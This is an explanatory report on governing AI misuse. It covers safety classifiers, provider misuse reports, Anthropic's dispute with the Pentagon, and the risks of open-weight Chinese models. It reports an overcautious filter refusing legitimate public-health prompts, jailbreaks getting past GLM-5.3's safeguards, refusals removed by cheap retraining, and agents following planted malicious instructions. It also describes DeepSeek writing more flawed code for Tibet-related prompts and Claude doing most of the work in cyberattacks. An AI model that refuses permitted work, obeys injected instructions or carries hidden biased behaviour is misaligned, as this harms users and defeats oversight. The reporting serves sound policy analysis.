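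Once a customer has an account, programs called classifiers score requests and answers, and can stop an answer before it is finished. In 2025 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested such classifiers against thousands of jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. The classifiers cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, and raised refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points.

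Even so low an error rate produces many errors on a popular service. Suppose customers have 100 million conversations a day and 1,000 of them are seriously harmful. A classifier that catches 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.4 percent of the rest will flag 950 harmful conversations and about 400,000 harmless ones. The harmful share of what it flags is then

$$\frac{950}{950 + 400{,}000} \approx 0.24\%$$

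or about 1 in 420. A provider cannot ban everyone on that evidence, so its investigators look for patterns across an account, or across several accounts that seem to belong to the same person.

Filters also block some legitimate requests. In 2025 Anthropic's commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem.

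### What misuse reports show

Several providers publish accounts of misuse they have stopped. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000.

The following month the company noticed a larger operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers posed as security testers and used Claude to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. They succeeded in a few cases, and Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them and told the public in November.

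In both cases the provider acted after some victims had been attacked. The bans still helped, because they interrupted the attacks and Anthropic could warn the organisations affected.

Nobody can tell from these reports how much misuse goes unnoticed. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since February 2024, or about two a month. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. Serious misuse may have been rare, or OpenAI may have missed most of it. If the number doubled next year, the cause could be more misuse or better detection.

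Providers also choose which cases to publish, and outsiders cannot see the logs. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic's November report lacked the technical details that other companies would need to check it or look for the same attackers. Providers cannot tell from a ban whether the person gave up or moved to a model that nobody monitors.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has had a special version called Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic relaxed its usage policy for this work. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

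In autumn 2025 the department began asking Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. The company also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For instance, a government may lawfully hold many separate records about a person, but until recently it would have needed a large staff to combine everyone's records.

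The department mainly argued that the government makes military decisions and a supplier should have no veto over lawful ones. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call in real time for permission to make an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the department's position, arguing that the military cannot plan properly if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

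On 24 February Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, but it refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. A formal notice the next week called Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Hegseth had also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits, which would have meant treating it as essential to national security.

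Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits. Once Claude was running on the department's systems, the company could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The classifier in Claude Gov recorded risk scores, but Anthropic could not read them. The limits were contractual, and Anthropic would probably have learned of a breach only from a leak or a news report.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had relied on two procurement laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had failed to give it a fair chance to respond. The government had first argued that Anthropic might tamper with its model during a military operation, but later conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. The day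 after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the department won in the other court, an appeals court in Washington, which upheld its decision on 25 September. The case concerned a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. The judges held by two votes to one that the department "had ample support" for regarding Claude as a risk in its systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

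On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not answered by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed similar rulings in the government's favor three times since 2018.

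Even Lin accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. A company's limits on use therefore last only as long as the customer needs that supplier. A statute against mass surveillance with AI would apply to the department whichever model it bought.

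The department's response was also a rule about origin. It used laws intended mainly for hostile foreign suppliers to exclude products because of who had made them.

### What changes when the weights are public

The developer of an open-weight model usually does not know who its users are, so it knows even less about their work than Anthropic knew about the Pentagon's. It can attach conditions to the licence, but it has to discover a breach before it can sue.

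Meta's early Llama licences prohibited military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at an institute of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted a Llama model to process military intelligence. Meta said this was unauthorised, but it could not take the model back. It learned of the use because the researchers had published a paper about it. Some other developers do not restrict use. Z.ai, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu, released its GLM-5.3 model in 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with it as long as they keep the copyright notice.

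Safeguards also become optional when a model is openly released. Z.ai said it had protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Screening and monitoring work only if whoever runs the model chooses to use them. The trained refusals come with the weights, but further training can remove them. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues retrained Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model with one chip and less than $200, after which it refused hardly any harmful requests.

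Running a large model costs more than altering it, but a criminal group could still afford to run one. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, which fit on one ordinary server with eight H100 chips when stored at 8 bits each.

### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese open-weight models. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) and the report both describe the committees' requests for documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The report has a classified annex, but its two most alarming public findings come from work by others.

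The first concerns GLM-5.3. According to the committees, an American developer (Anthropic) found that the model could build complete cyber exploits without human help, at a level comparable to Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) also reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards.

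Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has accused it of distilling Claude, so confirmation from elsewhere is useful. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The security firm Irregular found more modest capabilities in a private test. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but the leading models did better.

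Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 around the end of August. Restricting Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders a head start of a little under five months. This fits the UK AISI's finding that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, trailed the leading closed models in cyber ability by 4 to 7 months. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025.

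The committees' other example is a series of breaches at some of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. They cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source security testing tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. The breaches are therefore not evidence about GLM-5.3, though the two accounts appear close together.

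Whether anyone could have cut off the attacker's access to the DeepSeek model depends on how they ran it. DeepSeek could have noticed and closed an account on its paid service, much as Anthropic does, but nobody could have stopped the attacker from using downloaded weights. The breaches alone also don't show how much the model contributed, since criminals broke into banks long before they had AI.

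### The case for open release

Defenders can use the same abilities. A hospital or a small software firm can run GLM-5.3 over its own code without paying for a closed model or sending the code to anyone. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes a scanning service that Z.ai released for this purpose alongside the model, and Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge the benefit. However, an attacker may need only one of the many flaws that defenders have to find and repair. Scanning helps most where someone can install the repairs.

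Open weights also protect users from the supplier. In February 2026 several federal agencies cut off access to Claude within days of a post on social media. An agency running an open-weight model on its own machines could have kept using it during such a dispute, unless the agency was ordered to stop. Open weights also protect a company if its provider raises prices, withdraws an old model or wrongly closes its account.

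Researchers outside the large companies also depend on open weights. Much of the evidence on filtering biological data and on tracing one model to another comes from experiments that would have been impossible through a chat interface.

The usual argument for permitting release concerns marginal risk, meaning the harm that an open model adds to what people could already do with search engines, existing software and other models. On those grounds, the US Commerce Department recommended in July 2024 that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them yet. The argument is good for a model no better than those already public, but weaker for the first open model with a new ability. Each release of that kind also lowers the marginal risk of the next, because it adds to what people can already do.

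Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners for two weeks before publishing the weights. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying a release for safety reasons. Two weeks is long enough to fix some of the flaws the model finds, but it is much shorter than the months for which Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

### Restrictions by country of origin

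Governments cannot see how people use an open-weight model, so some have returned to regulating models by origin. In early 2025 Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state devices, and Australia banned it from government devices. The American defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in Congress in June 2025, would bar federal agencies from using AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with some exceptions. A council that Congress created in 2018 would keep the list of banned products, under the same law that the Pentagon later used against Anthropic.

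The House committees recommend a wider programme that includes building American open-weight models, finding out which models companies already run, and deterring illicit extraction. The committees relied on the September 2026 advisory in which three American security agencies accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models. Distillation may be a reason to penalise the developers, but it does not by itself make their models dangerous to use.

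A ban is easiest to justify for an app, because the app may send users' data to servers in China. This is a weaker reason to ban downloaded weights, because an agency can run them on a computer with no internet connection.

Bans on weights are also hard to apply. Suppose a software firm in Denver downloads Alibaba's Qwen, trains it further on insurance claims and sells it as "ClaimWise". A second firm builds ClaimWise into its billing software, and a federal hospital buys the software. The hospital's supplier may not know that any part of the product is Chinese. The committees contrast this with Huawei's telecoms equipment. Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment, but officials could physically inspect it on the masts.

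Comparing two models' predictions can help identify a model's origin. This works fairly well when one model started from the other's weights, as ClaimWise did, but the tester needs access to both models and a reason to suspect the connection. Requiring suppliers to disclose where their models came from would be cheaper, and many would comply because they have nothing to hide. Legislators would still have to decide how much retraining, if any, turns a Chinese model into an American one.

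Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen for customer service because it was good, fast and cheap. A ban covering Qwen would raise such a firm's costs or worsen its service. It would not affect the South Korean attacker, who was not following procurement rules.

### Whether origin predicts danger

CAISI's evaluations give the best public evidence on Chinese models, though CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to outcompete them. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's models resisted jailbreaks weakly. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as agents based on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on.

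The next year's results were less clear-cut. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, an American model about six months older, and called its performance on safeguards and security "mixed". So two developers in the same country, assessed a year apart, had rather different records. CAISI also found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 surpassed GLM-5.2 in cyber tests.

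*Red Lines* (2026), a report from the think tank CNAS, argues that Chinese AI is a serious and growing threat to American security and counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a Chinese model is more likely to be one whose safeguards anyone can remove. This makes origin look like a better predictor of risk than it is. An equally capable open model from France or the United States would give an attacker the same help, and the models that broke into Hugging Face in July were American.

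A model's origin is more useful for judging what its developer might have hidden. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19 percent of the time in ordinary tests, but 27 percent of the time when the prompt said the system was for an industrial site in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this could be an unintended side effect of training the model to follow political rules. Buyers would probably miss such a pattern in ordinary tests, because few people would think to mention Tibet.

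For a power company or a defence contractor, that is a sensible reason to avoid a supplier under a rival government's influence. Michael made almost the same argument about Claude, a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and the government later conceded that the argument applied equally to other models. A buyer who cannot inspect a model has to rely partly on trust in its maker, but a ban based on distrust of the maker protects only the buyer's own systems. How much an attacker can do with a downloaded model depends on the model's abilities, not on the country it came from.
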